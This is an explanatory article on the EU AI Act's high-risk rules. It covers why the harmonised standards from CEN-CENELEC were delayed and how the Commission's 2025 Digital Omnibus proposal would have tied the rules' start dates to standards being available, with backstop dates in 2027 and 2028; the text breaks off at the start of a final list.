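# The Digital Omnibus on AI and the proposal to start the AI Act's high-risk rules only when standards are ready

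## The high-risk rules, their original start dates and the role of standards

In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed that the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems start a set time after it confirmed that technical standards or other compliance tools were available. The proposal also set a latest start date in case the Commission never confirmed this. The European Parliament and the Council of member states' ministers removed the confirmation requirement and adopted fixed start dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

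The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It regulates AI systems according to the harm they could do. It bans nine practices, including social scoring. Most systems face light duties or none, but high-risk systems are subject to a long list of obligations. The high-risk rules are Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which cover how systems are classified, the requirements they must meet, and the duties of the organisations that make or use them. Most of those duties fall on the provider, which develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer, which uses the system professionally, has fewer duties.

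"Digital Omnibus on AI" refers to both the Commission's proposal, COM(2025) 836 of 19 November 2025, and the regulation that Parliament and Council later adopted. The two texts differ on when the high-risk rules start.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

A system becomes high-risk either because of its use or because of the product it belongs to.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and a system on that list is called an Annex III system. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. The European Commission's *Article 6* text exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm. A system may qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, looks for departures from earlier human decisions without replacing human review, or does preparatory work for an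 assessment. A program that converts CVs into a common format might qualify, but one that scores applicants almost certainly would not, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A provider that relies on the exception must write down its reasoning before the system goes on the market and must register the system in an EU database.

Annex I lists EU product laws on medical devices, toys and other goods. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by these laws, or be such a product itself, and the product must need an assessment by an outside body before sale. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. An AI component that keeps a surgical robot's instrument away from healthy tissue has a safety function, so it is high-risk if the law on medical devices also requires an outside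 assessment of the robot.

Much of the AI inside regulated products does not meet this threshold. The European Union's 2026 regulation makes explicit that software serving only convenience, automation or better performance, with no bearing on safety, is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. It also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the AI requirements will come from sectoral law rather than directly from the AI Act.

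### The requirements in Articles 8 to 15

A recruitment tool and a surgical component face the same requirements, in Section 2 of Chapter III:

- **Article 8:** the system must comply with the articles that follow, in light of its intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.
- **Article 9:** the provider must run a risk management system and bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level.
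- **Article 10:** the data for training, validating and testing the system must meet quality criteria, which include a check for bias.
- **Article 11:** the provider must draw up technical documentation from which authorities can judge compliance.
- **Article 12:** the system must keep automatic logs of events.
- **Article 13:** deployers must receive instructions that explain what the system can and cannot do.
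- **Article 14:** people must be able to oversee the system while it runs.
- **Article 15:** the system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Section 3 adds duties for the organisations themselves, such as the quality management system that Article 17 requires of every provider.

### How a requirement becomes a standard

Words like "acceptable" and "appropriate" are deliberately vague. The European Ombudsman has explained that, since 1985, EU product legislation has set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The AI Act follows this model, so the legislature sets the outcome and engineers work out how to achieve it and test for it. In a guide to standard setting under the Act, Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023) note another advantage, which is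 that experts can update a standard when the state of the art changes without a change to the Act.

The process begins with a formal request from the Commission setting out which parts of a law the standards should cover and by when. Representatives of the national governments approve the text. The Commission sent the AI Act request in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, two organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. The request covers ten subjects, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Eight correspond to the requirements above: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The other two are quality management and conformity assessment, the procedure a provider uses to show that its system complies.

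A joint committee, JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Its experts are not paid by the two organisations and may not disclose their working drafts. While the committee drafts a standard, the national standards bodies suspend their own work on the same subject. A draft moves forward only by consensus, and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, noted in 2024 that consensus was taking longer to reach than expected.

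A finished draft goes to public enquiry, where anyone with an interest may comment through a national body. The national bodies then cast a weighted vote and, under CEN's rules, must justify a "no". According to CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards* page, a draft that wins 100% approval can go straight to publication. Otherwise the experts revise it and submit it to a second weighted vote, called the formal vote. If that fails, the technical boards of the two organisations decide the next step under the CEN-CENELEC rules.

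Revision between the votes can remove content from a standard. National bodies often send in conflicting comments, and Pouget and colleagues warn that a working group may cut the disputed material. The result is easier to pass, but it may no longer cover everything the Commission requested.

After a successful vote, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and every member country must adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any that conflict with it. Publication alone has no special effect under the AI Act. The Commission must first assess whether the standard fulfils the request and matches the law. In some other fields it hires consultants to help, but for the AI Act it decided to do the assessment itself. If it is satisfied, it adopts an implementing act that cites the standard in the Official Journal, the Union's gazette. An annex to the standard shows which clause covers which legal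 requirement.

Citation creates the presumption of conformity. Authorities and courts must presume that a system which follows the cited standard meets the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the system has to show that it does not conform. *Article 40*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, limits the presumption "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". If the drafters cut a difficult topic from a standard, a provider that follows it therefore gets no presumption on that topic and must work out how to comply itself.

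### What a provider lacks without a standard

The European Commission's *Article 15* text requires the firm that sells the CV-sorting tool to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to declare that level, with the metrics used, in the instructions. It gives no figure or metric, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) shows that even the meaning of "accuracy" is open. The Act does not define the word. In its request to CEN and CENELEC, the Commission explained it as a system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed, and cautioned against confusing this with statistical accuracy, the share of correct predictions on a set of data. What counts as good performance therefore depends on the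 task. The developer of a skin cancer detector may care most about missing as few cancers as possible, while the developer of a filter for job applications is more likely to worry about disadvantaging protected groups. Our recruitment firm would have to choose a metric, a set of test data and a pass mark, and defend these choices to an authority that might have chosen differently.

It gets harder. The technical documentation has to state the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups, and not only overall. Two models can be right equally often and still disagree about the same applicant. Frohnapfel and colleagues propose to measure this with a "conflict ratio". The provider trains many models of similar overall accuracy, runs one applicant through all of them, and divides the number of models on the minority side by the total:

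conflict ratio = min(models that predict "yes", models that predict "no") / all models

If 70 of 100 models would invite an applicant and 30 would not, the ratio is 0.3. Zero means full agreement, and the maximum, 0.5, means an even split, where whether the applicant is invited depends on which model the firm happened to ship. The measure is sensible, but it is a researchers' proposal, and a provider that adopted it today could not be sure that an authority would accept it.

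Robustness, roughly the stability of a system's performance when its inputs change, raises the same difficulty. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares two studies of medical image classifiers built on the same general type of neural network. In one, researchers tested a classifier that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides by deliberately manipulating the images in six ways, each at three strengths. In the other, developers trained a classifier to find signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American X-rays to see whether it would still perform well in a different population. Both teams compared performance before and after the change and could reasonably say they had tested robustness. But a good result on one test would reveal little about how a system would do on the other, and Article 15 does not specify which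 test a provider needs.

It is debatable how much of this a standard would settle. In food safety, experts can set a limit for lead in parts per million, and a laboratory can test for it. Pouget and colleagues think comparable numbers are unlikely for AI because the products are too varied and too new. They expect standards to prescribe a process instead, including who should judge a risk and which techniques and checklists to use. Tamponi and colleagues go further, arguing that the planned standards on robustness are too general to guide the choice of tests at all and need domain-specific standards to supplement them. A provider without a standard therefore probably lacks an agreed method, and the legal protection that comes with following it, rather than a numerical limit.

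### Voluntary standards and binding duties

Providers do not have to use harmonised standards. They may interpret the Act themselves, take legal advice or follow an industry handbook. If their systems meet the requirements, they have complied, although they do not get the presumption of conformity. The duties can therefore apply in law even when no standard exists.

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tried out such a substitute. They rebuilt the software of an art installation that reads visitors' facial expressions and assessed its reliability and fairness, two of the six dimensions in a catalogue of criteria from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The assessment exposed a lack of demographic information in the data and led to a more accurate model, but they concluded that such catalogues cannot replace harmonised standards as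 proof of compliance.

For some systems, the absence of standards also changes who checks them. Article 43 sets out the conformity assessment that a provider must complete before it puts a high-risk system on the market. Annex III has eight points, and for points 2 to 8, which include recruitment and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system under a procedure called internal control, whether or not standards exist. Without a standard to follow, the recruitment firm would carry out the same self-assessment with less to support its conclusion.

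The rules differ for biometrics, point 1 of Annex III. According to the copy of the list in Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)*, this point covers remote identification of people, their categorisation by sensitive characteristics, and emotion recognition, but not systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Under the European Commission's *Article 43* text, a provider that has applied harmonised standards may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor designated under the Act. If no standards exist and the Commission has issued no technical rules in their place, the provider must use a notified body, which examines its quality management and technical documentation. A provider that applies only part of a standard must do the same. As things stand, a commercial provider of an emotion recognition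 system like the one Autischer and colleagues self-certified could not lawfully rely on self-assessment once the rules apply.

Annex I systems go through the assessment that their own product law prescribes, with the AI requirements added. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it has applied harmonised standards for the product. If the product contains high-risk AI, Article 43 allows this only when the manufacturer has also applied standards, or the Commission's substitute rules, that cover all the AI requirements. The 2026 regulation reworded that paragraph of Article 43 but kept the condition. A manufacturer that had applied all the product standards could still need an outside assessor because the AI standards were missing.

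Common specifications and guidelines can also fill in the Act's general terms. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission may adopt under *Article 41* of the Act when suitable standards are missing. Like standards, they give a presumption of conformity. The Commission's guidelines, such as its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), explain how to apply the Act, but they are not binding and give no presumption of conformity.

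### The start dates of 2024

The AI Act, as enacted in 2024, set fixed start dates for the high-risk rules that did not depend on any of these documents. Article 113 made 2 August 2026 the general date of application, which covered Annex III systems because they had no separate date. For Annex I systems, Article 6(1) and the corresponding obligations were to apply a year later, from 2 August 2027.

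The start dates rested on an expectation about when the standards would be ready. Providers need a standard well before the duty it explains takes effect, since they may have to redesign a system, collect new data or book an assessor. Pouget and colleagues thought it ideal to have the standards about a year ahead, which for Annex III systems meant the summer of 2025. By then, CEN and CENELEC had already missed their first deadline, in April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

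## Why the standards were late, 2023 to November 2025

The European Commission requested the standards before the text of the AI Act was final. It put out a draft request, *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2022), for comment in December 2022. It adopted the request on 22 May 2023, more than a year before Parliament and Council adopted the Act. CEN and CENELEC accepted the request and had until 30 April 2025 to deliver the standards on all ten subjects.

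### The request and its deadlines

By the summer of 2024 the Act had its final wording, and the request no longer matched it. The Commission had to replace the whole annex that set out what each standard should contain. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported "significant delays". The Commission responded in January 2025 with its *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025), which would give them four more months, until 31 August 2025.

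The European Commission did not adopt the change until 23 June 2025. Its *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the old request outright but kept the ten subjects and the August deadline, then ten weeks away. CEN and CENELEC had two months to submit an updated work programme, so it could arrive about a week before that deadline.

Hardly anyone involved can have expected the standards by August. *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025, Euronews) reported in April that CEN and CENELEC had said the work would "extend into 2026". The June decision's other provisions probably mattered more. They brought the request into line with the adopted Act, moved its expiry from February 2026 to February 2027, and required a progress report every three months instead of every six.

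In September 2025 the committee's secretariat briefed national officials in Brussels. Its slides, which the Council of the European Union circulated as *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give the new deadline as August 2026, which contradicts the decision itself. They also put delivery of the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, so on the drafters' own forecast most or all of the standards would arrive after the rules had started.

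### Who was drafting

JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, draws on organisations from more than 20 countries and divides its work among five working groups. One group coordinates, and each of the other four covers one area: operational matters such as risk and quality management; engineering matters such as data quality and bias; the "trustworthiness framework", which includes human oversight and accuracy; and cybersecurity.

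Seven Commission officials follow the committee as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they don't write the standards or vote on them. In February 2025, two months before the deadline, the Commission had about a dozen officials review every draft against the checklist it uses for finished standards. According to the Commission, they found problems with the level of detail in the requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

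People disagree about whose interests the committee represents. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, counted 143 members and found that 54 came from companies and 24 from consultancies, together 55% (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). The Commission, answering an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, cited a survey by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both counts could be right if some of the independents are consultants, but outsiders cannot check because the committee does not publish its experts' affiliations. The Commission also defended a large role for industry, because companies have much of the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards.

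### Why agreement was slow

Some of the delay came from the subject matter. Product standards traditionally deal with physical safety, and no laboratory test can determine how much more often a recruitment tool should be allowed to reject women than men. Under the request, specifications must reduce risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, with "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. The Commission acknowledged in its January 2025 draft that nobody had written such detailed specifications on the basis of product safety law before. That same month, the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that fundamental rights "might appear as a new challenge" for standard setters. The European Ombudsman noted that CEN and CENELEC would face "broader discretionary choices" about how high-risk systems should be designed and used. Committees that work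 by consensus are badly suited to making such choices quickly.

Adopting existing international standards saved less time than it might have. CEN and CENELEC often adopt standards from ISO and IEC, the global standards bodies, but the request allowed this only where a standard was compatible with the Act's purpose, definitions and obligations. The obvious candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, for which companies already sold certification. The Commission examined whether it could satisfy Article 17, on quality management, and ruled it unsuitable because its concept of risk and overall objectives differed from the Act's. ISO management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. In the AI Act, risk means the probability and severity of harm, including harm to people outside the firm. A company could therefore manage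 risks to its own objectives very well under ISO/IEC 42001 while neglecting harm to others, such as applicants its software rejects.

JTC 21 went on to develop its own quality management standard. It kept some ISO-led projects, including one on logging, but these followed ISO's timetable. The three-month international ballot on the logging standard was not due to open until 18 November 2025.

JTC 21 also had too few experienced drafters, though it had plenty of participants. The secretariat's slides list the many experts "new to standards drafting" among the difficulties. In a newsletter on the delay, Adam Leon Smith mentions the standards organisations' limited resources and calls JTC 21 one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Having more participants made the standards more representative, but it also meant more comments to resolve and more people who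 had to agree.

Smith adds that EU standards have been late before. Cement makers have spent more than a decade revising one standard. Under the Radio Equipment Directive, nearly all manufacturers covered by certain cybersecurity duties had to plan for expensive outside assessments until standards arrived in 2025. These cases make it less likely that JTC 21 was unusually slow, and they suggest that the legislature should have foreseen delays when it wrote fixed dates into the AI Act.

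In April 2025 the European Trade Union Confederation, which runs a bulletin on the committee's work, warned of delays but still expected the drafts to reach public consultation one after another over the summer, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The summer passed without this happening. The November edition, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), gives the position on the eve of the Commission's proposal:

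| Subject of the draft | Article of the AI Act | State in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | In public enquiry until 22 January 2026 |
| Risk management | 9 | Working group still dealing with requests to reconsider the clause on the risk management process |
| Data quality, and bias | 10 | Working drafts tentatively expected in December |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 | New scope approved, drafting in progress |
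| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | New scope approved, drafting in progress |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft with the Commission for a preview before public enquiry |

The quality management draft, which covers how a provider organises itself, was the furthest along, and the working group had agreed on it unanimously. The drafts on bias, accuracy and oversight, which cover how the system treats people, were far behind it.

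### The shortcuts of October 2025

On 30 September that year, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise all their committees, stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through public enquiry.

Between 14 and 16 October the boards adopted two exceptional measures to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. Under the first, they asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee. The group would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". Until then, the working groups had written the drafts themselves.

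The second measure removed the formal vote for any draft with a positive result at public enquiry. Ordinarily, if the experts make technical changes to a draft after the enquiry, the national bodies vote on it again. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, under the new rule, the committee would deal with the comments in the next version, which it would begin preparing immediately after publication. A national body could therefore point out a mistake during the enquiry and still see it in the published standard. A provider that built its system around the first version might soon have to adapt it to the second.

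The leaders of several of the standards projects objected at once. In a letter, they argued that handing drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation, according to *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) by MLex, a regulatory news service. CEN and CENELEC replied the same day. They called the departure from the usual process "exceptional" and justified it by the need to deliver on time, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). They added that every draft would still go to a public enquiry open to all national members and stakeholders. The committee's chair then prepared an implementation plan intended to address some of the concerns.

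*Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, identified trustworthiness, datasets and bias as the subjects of the fast-tracked drafts. The objection has some force because consensus had been hardest to reach on these subjects, and a small group can finish a text without settling the disagreement behind it. The public enquiry is a safeguard, but a weaker one if nobody has to act on the comments before publication.

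Even if everything went to plan, the shortcuts could not get the standards ready in time for the original start date. The fourth quarter of 2026 begins two months after the Annex III rules were due to start, and the Commission would still have to assess each standard and cite it in the Official Journal before it had any legal effect.

### Authorities, assessors and guidance

Other preparations were also late. Member states should have set up their national supervisors by August 2025. In November the Commission reported delays in designating both these supervisors and the conformity assessment bodies, the independent organisations that check certain systems before sale.

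The gaps made one another worse. Without standards or the Commission's substitute rules, a commercial provider of an emotion recognition system must use a notified body. If none is available, the provider cannot lawfully complete the assessment. The provider of a recruitment tool does not face that obstacle, because it assesses its own system whether or not standards exist.

The Commission's own guidance was also incomplete. In November 2025 it was still preparing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, the requirements themselves, the duties of providers and deployers, and how responsibility is shared along the supply chain. It could also have adopted common specifications, which would have given providers a presumption of conformity without waiting for JTC 21. In its reply to the Ombudsman's inquiry of 26 September 2025, the Commission wrote that it was not planning any "at this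 stage". It said it would reconsider if the standards from CEN and CENELEC proved inadequate, and that in the meantime it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, though this would not have the same legal effect.

### "Stop the clock"

Companies concluded from all this that the rules should wait. In early July 2025 the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked in an open letter for a two-year pause in the Act's obligations for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called for a pause in June. The Commission refused, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 4 July that there would be no stopping the clock, no grace period and no pause.

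The Commission's position had never been quite that firm on standards. In April a spokesperson had told Euronews that it might offer "alternative solutions" if the standards were late (Kroet, 2025). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of digital policy, also said in 2025 that the EU needed standards and guidelines to support the Act "before it starts to apply". If that is right and the standards cannot be ready in time, the start date has to move. Yet in its reply to the Ombudsman the Commission still treated the start date as fixed, and wrote that any alternatives would have to be available by then.

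The argument became more specific in the call for evidence on the digital simplification package, which ran from 16 September to 14 October 2025. The high-risk rules were the most debated AI topic. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), a broad majority of the businesses that responded, especially large ones, wanted a different timeline. Some proposed a grace period of about a year without penalties. Others, particularly in sectors such as medical devices, machinery and railways, wanted sector-specific rules or a staggered start. A third group wanted to postpone the rules until the standards had been adopted and published, with suggestions ranging from 6 to 24 months.

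The last of these, a business proposal, is close to the link the Commission would propose a month later. Almost all the NGOs that responded opposed a delay, along with some standardisation bodies and citizens. They argued that it would send the wrong signal to companies about to invest in compliance. This is a serious objection, since a firm that prepares early bears costs that a competitor betting on a postponement avoids. Many small businesses asked for guidance, support tools and subsidised assessments, and not necessarily for changes to the law.

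The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, six days after CMS had seen "no firm sign of a broad delay". JTC 21 was holding a plenary meeting in Copenhagen at the time, where the Commission stressed the urgency of the "long-overdue standards", according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

### The Commission's evidence

In the explanatory memorandum to its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the European Commission argued that its consultations had revealed problems that might keep important parts of the AI Act from working properly once they applied. It named delays in designating authorities and assessment bodies, and a lack of standards, guidance and compliance tools. It said these problems would raise costs for businesses and public bodies and slow innovation. The first remedy it listed was to link the start of the high-risk rules to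 the availability of standards or other support.

Most of the consultations covered more than the AI Act. The Commission counted 718 responses to three consultations on AI adoption, cybersecurity and data in spring 2025. The AI consultation included a questionnaire with 230 responses, in which 52 AI developers described uncertainty about the Act's scope and rules as a major obstacle. The autumn call for evidence covered topics from cookie banners to incident reporting and drew 513 responses according to the memorandum, or 512 according to the staff working document. Business associations and companies sent 63% of these responses, NGOs 9.4%, trade unions 2.2% and consumer organisations 1.6%. A separate panel received 106 responses from small and medium-sized firms.

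These figures are good evidence that companies were worried about the timetable. They cannot show how many respondents supported the mechanism the Commission chose, because the call for evidence did not ask them to vote on a finished version of it and they were not a representative sample.

The Commission estimated that the proposal as a whole might save EUR 297.2 to 433.2 million. That total also covers, among other things, lighter documentation duties for somewhat larger firms, fewer registrations and the end of companies' obligation to train staff in AI literacy. The memorandum's section on savings gives no breakdown, so the figure cannot be used to estimate the savings from a later start. *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, published by the Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, criticised the savings estimates for the wider package as "overly simplistic and one-sided" and warned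 that negative effects could outweigh the savings.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, the study in which it normally compares the options for a new law. It described the amendments as technical and wrote that there were no policy options "that could meaningfully be tested and compared". This is hard to accept for the start date, because businesses had just proposed three different designs for a postponement to the Commission, with delays of between 6 months and 2 years. It could have compared these with one another, with common specifications, and with keeping the original dates.

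An assessment would also have had to weigh what people lose while the rules are not in force. In the memorandum, the Commission claimed that the proposal should not change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the requirements and the systems they cover stay the same. But in the staff working document, it acknowledged that a later start could delay the Act's benefits for those rights. It weighed this against the risk that rules applied on time would "practically not be feasible or extremely costly", which would restrict the freedom to conduct a business, and concluded in a single paragraph that the delay "appears proportionate".

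## How the proposed start date would have been calculated

Under the Commission's proposal, the high-risk rules would have started early if there was early confirmation that compliance tools were available. Without confirmation, the rules would have started on the backstop dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Parliament and Council later dropped this method.

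### The text of point (d)

Article 113 of the AI Act, as enacted in 2024, set a general start date, with exceptions in points (a), (b) and (c). The European Commission added another exception, point (d), for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III in Article 1(31) of its proposal.

Point (d) made the start of these sections depend on a Commission decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance with Chapter III are available". Recital 22 of the proposal lists harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines as possible measures. The rules would have applied to Annex III systems 6 months after the decision and to Annex I systems 12 months after it.

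The rest of point (d) set the backstop dates. They would have applied if the Commission adopted no decision, or adopted one so late that the waiting period ended after the backstop date.

If D is the date of the confirming decision, the calculation is:

Annex III rules start on the earlier of (D + 6 months) and 2 December 2027

Annex I rules start on the earlier of (D + 12 months) and 2 August 2028

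Without a decision, D has no value and only the backstop date applies. Two days after publishing the proposal, the European Commission explained the same calculation to national officials in a presentation, *Digital Omnibus* (2025). Its diagram shows a decision as the "trigger", a transition phase for each annex, and two dates on which the rules "apply in any case".

One decision would have started both countdowns. Point (d) did not provide for separate decisions on individual requirements, so if the cybersecurity standard was ready and the data quality standard was not, the Commission could not have started the cybersecurity requirement alone. Both countdowns would have run from the day the Commission adopted the decision, so if publication in the Official Journal took another two weeks, providers would have lost two weeks of their waiting period.

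Because the formula takes the earlier of two dates, a decision could only bring the start forward from the backstop date. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides presented to national officials in December 2025, describes the decision as the trigger for "the earlier application of the high-risk rules". CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, a news item from a civil society project on digital policy, also describes a power to accelerate the start, but adds that the Commission could "move deadlines again" after the law was adopted. This is misleading if it suggests further postponements, because under point (d) the Commission could start the countdown but could not stop it or push back a backstop date.

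### Worked dates

The table applies the formula to three possible decision dates and to the case of no decision. It measures delays from the original start dates, which are 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I.

| Confirming decision (D) | Annex III rules start | Delay | Annex I rules start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 1 June 2027 | about 10 months | 1 December 2027 | about 4 months |
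| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | about 13 months | 1 March 2028 | about 7 months |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 16 months | 1 July 2028 | about 11 months |
| None | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 16 months | 2 August 2028 (backstop) | 12 months |

If the decision had come on 1 December 2026, the firm that sells the CV-sorting tool would have had to comply from 1 June 2027, and the maker of the surgical robot from 1 December 2027. Systems already on the market before their start date would have stayed outside the rules until their design changed significantly.

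A decision on 1 July 2027 would have come too late to affect the recruitment firm, because six months later is 1 January 2028, after the backstop date of 2 December 2027. The cut-off for Annex III was 2 June 2027, six months before that backstop. The cut-off for Annex I was 2 August 2027, twelve months before its backstop of 2 August 2028. A decision between the two cut-offs would have affected only Annex I systems, and would have brought their start date forward by at most two months.

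The Commission told the national officials that triggering the rules by decision would make no sense after 2 June 2027. This is correct for Annex III, but a decision could still have had some effect for Annex I for another two months. That effect was perhaps too small to justify adopting one.

The formula had no earliest start date, so a proposal meant to delay the rules could have brought some of them forward. Suppose that Parliament and Council had kept the condition, that the regulation had entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the adopted one did, and that the Commission had adopted its decision the same day. The Annex III rules would have started on 27 January 2027, almost six months late, but the Annex I rules would have started on 27 July 2027, six days before their original date. If faster negotiations had allowed entry into force and a decision on 1 April 2026, the Annex I rules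 would have started four months early.

The high-risk rules could have started before their original dates, though this was very unlikely because CEN and CENELEC did not expect the standards to be available before the fourth quarter of 2026. A clause ruling out an earlier start would have removed the possibility.

Before the proposal came out, many people had expected a blanket one-year delay, according to CMS. That would have moved the start dates to 2 August 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The Commission's formula gave Annex III systems an earlier start than the one-year delay if the decision came before 2 February 2027, and a later one if it came after. It could never have given Annex I systems a later start, because its backstop was also 2 August 2028.

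All of these dates depend on the amending regulation entering into force before 2 August 2026. If the negotiations had run past that day, the Annex III rules would have started on their original date, and the new law would then have had to suspend them. CADE asked whether authorities might pursue infringements during such a gap that the legislature would later excuse. To avoid this situation, the Commission proposed that the regulation enter into force on the third day after publication, citing the "imminent general application" of the AI Act as the reason for urgency. The Irish law firm William Fry recommended in *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) that companies continue preparing for the high-risk rules because it was unclear whether the proposal would pass.

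### Where "up to 16 months" comes from

Many summaries described the proposal simply as a delay of up to 16 months. CIO Dive, a trade publication, gave that figure in its account of the Commission's press release, and Romano's *EU Commission proposes postponement and simplification for high-risk artificial intelligence standards* reported a postponement "by 16 months at most". The figure is the time between 2 August 2026, the original start date for Annex III systems, and 2 December 2027, their backstop date. It does not appear in point (d) or recital 22.

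The 16-month figure is therefore a maximum, and it is correct only for Annex III systems. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) applies it to high-risk systems in general, but the longest possible delay for Annex I systems was 12 months. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) describes a timeline "adjusted to a maximum of 16 months", which could also lead a reader to think that the rules would start within 16 months of the proposal. The Annex III backstop date was more than two years after the proposal.

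Recital 22 is inconsistent about the initial start date. It gives 2 August 2026 for all the obligations in Sections 1 to 3, although Annex I systems had until 2 August 2027. Counted from the 2026 date, the longest delay for Annex I systems would be 24 months. But the end of the recital states that the two groups had different initial dates, so 12 months, counted from 2 August 2027, is the better figure.

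### Why there were two waiting periods and a latest date

National officials asked the Commission why it had not simply moved the start dates. The Commission answered that the original timetable had not matched the time that implementation required, and that its proposal would tie the rules to tools that offer legal certainty. There is a good argument for this approach, because a new fixed date depends on a new forecast, and CEN and CENELEC had already missed the April and August 2025 deadlines. If the forecast is too optimistic, the rules start before the tools are ready, and if it is too pessimistic, people wait for protection that companies can already provide. A start date that follows the tools reduces both risks, although companies then cannot know the date in advance.

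The Commission nevertheless wanted to limit the delay. It wrote in the explanatory memorandum that the flexibility should last "only for a limited time" and end on a definite date. It later told national officials that the two end dates were a safeguard and also provided predictability.

The backstop dates also reduced the incentive to delay the standards, though the Commission did not mention this. Without a latest date, anyone able to slow the drafting of the standards could also have postponed the law, and the companies that the rules cover take part in that drafting. Some incentive remained, because providers of Annex III systems would still have gained the full 16 months if slow drafting had held up the decision until after 2 June 2027.

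Because the rules would have started by 2 December 2027 at the latest, the six-month waiting period was not guaranteed. If the Commission had cited the last standard in the Official Journal on 1 October 2027, the recruitment firm would have had two months to adapt to it. When officials asked about this, the Commission said it was preparing guidelines to help in the meantime and aimed to publish them well before that date. It added that harmonised standards are voluntary. Both points are fair, but guidelines, unlike harmonised standards, give no presumption of conformity.

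The Commission justified the longer waiting period for Annex I systems mainly on the ground that the AI Act already gave them more time. In recital 22 it called the distinction "consistent with the difference between the initial dates of application" and wrote that it aimed to provide the time needed for adaptation. The formula would, however, have narrowed the gap between the two groups' start dates from the original 12 months to 6 months after an early decision, or to 8 months if both backstop dates applied.

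A stronger reason for the difference is that an Annex I product needs an assessment by an outside body. The maker of the surgical robot has to adapt the product and then wait for an assessor, while the recruitment firm assesses its own tool. This reason does not apply to every Annex III system, because the provider of an emotion recognition system may also need a notified body and would still have had only six months.

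The Commission also did not explain in the recital or the memorandum why it chose 6 and 12 months. Pouget and colleagues had thought standards should ideally be available about a year before the rules applied. The Annex I period matched that, but the Annex III period was half as long. Six months may be enough to update documents and testing procedures, but it is short for a firm that discovers it needs new training data.

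### Which parts of the Act would have moved

Point (d) covered only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The other main parts of the Act would have kept their dates:

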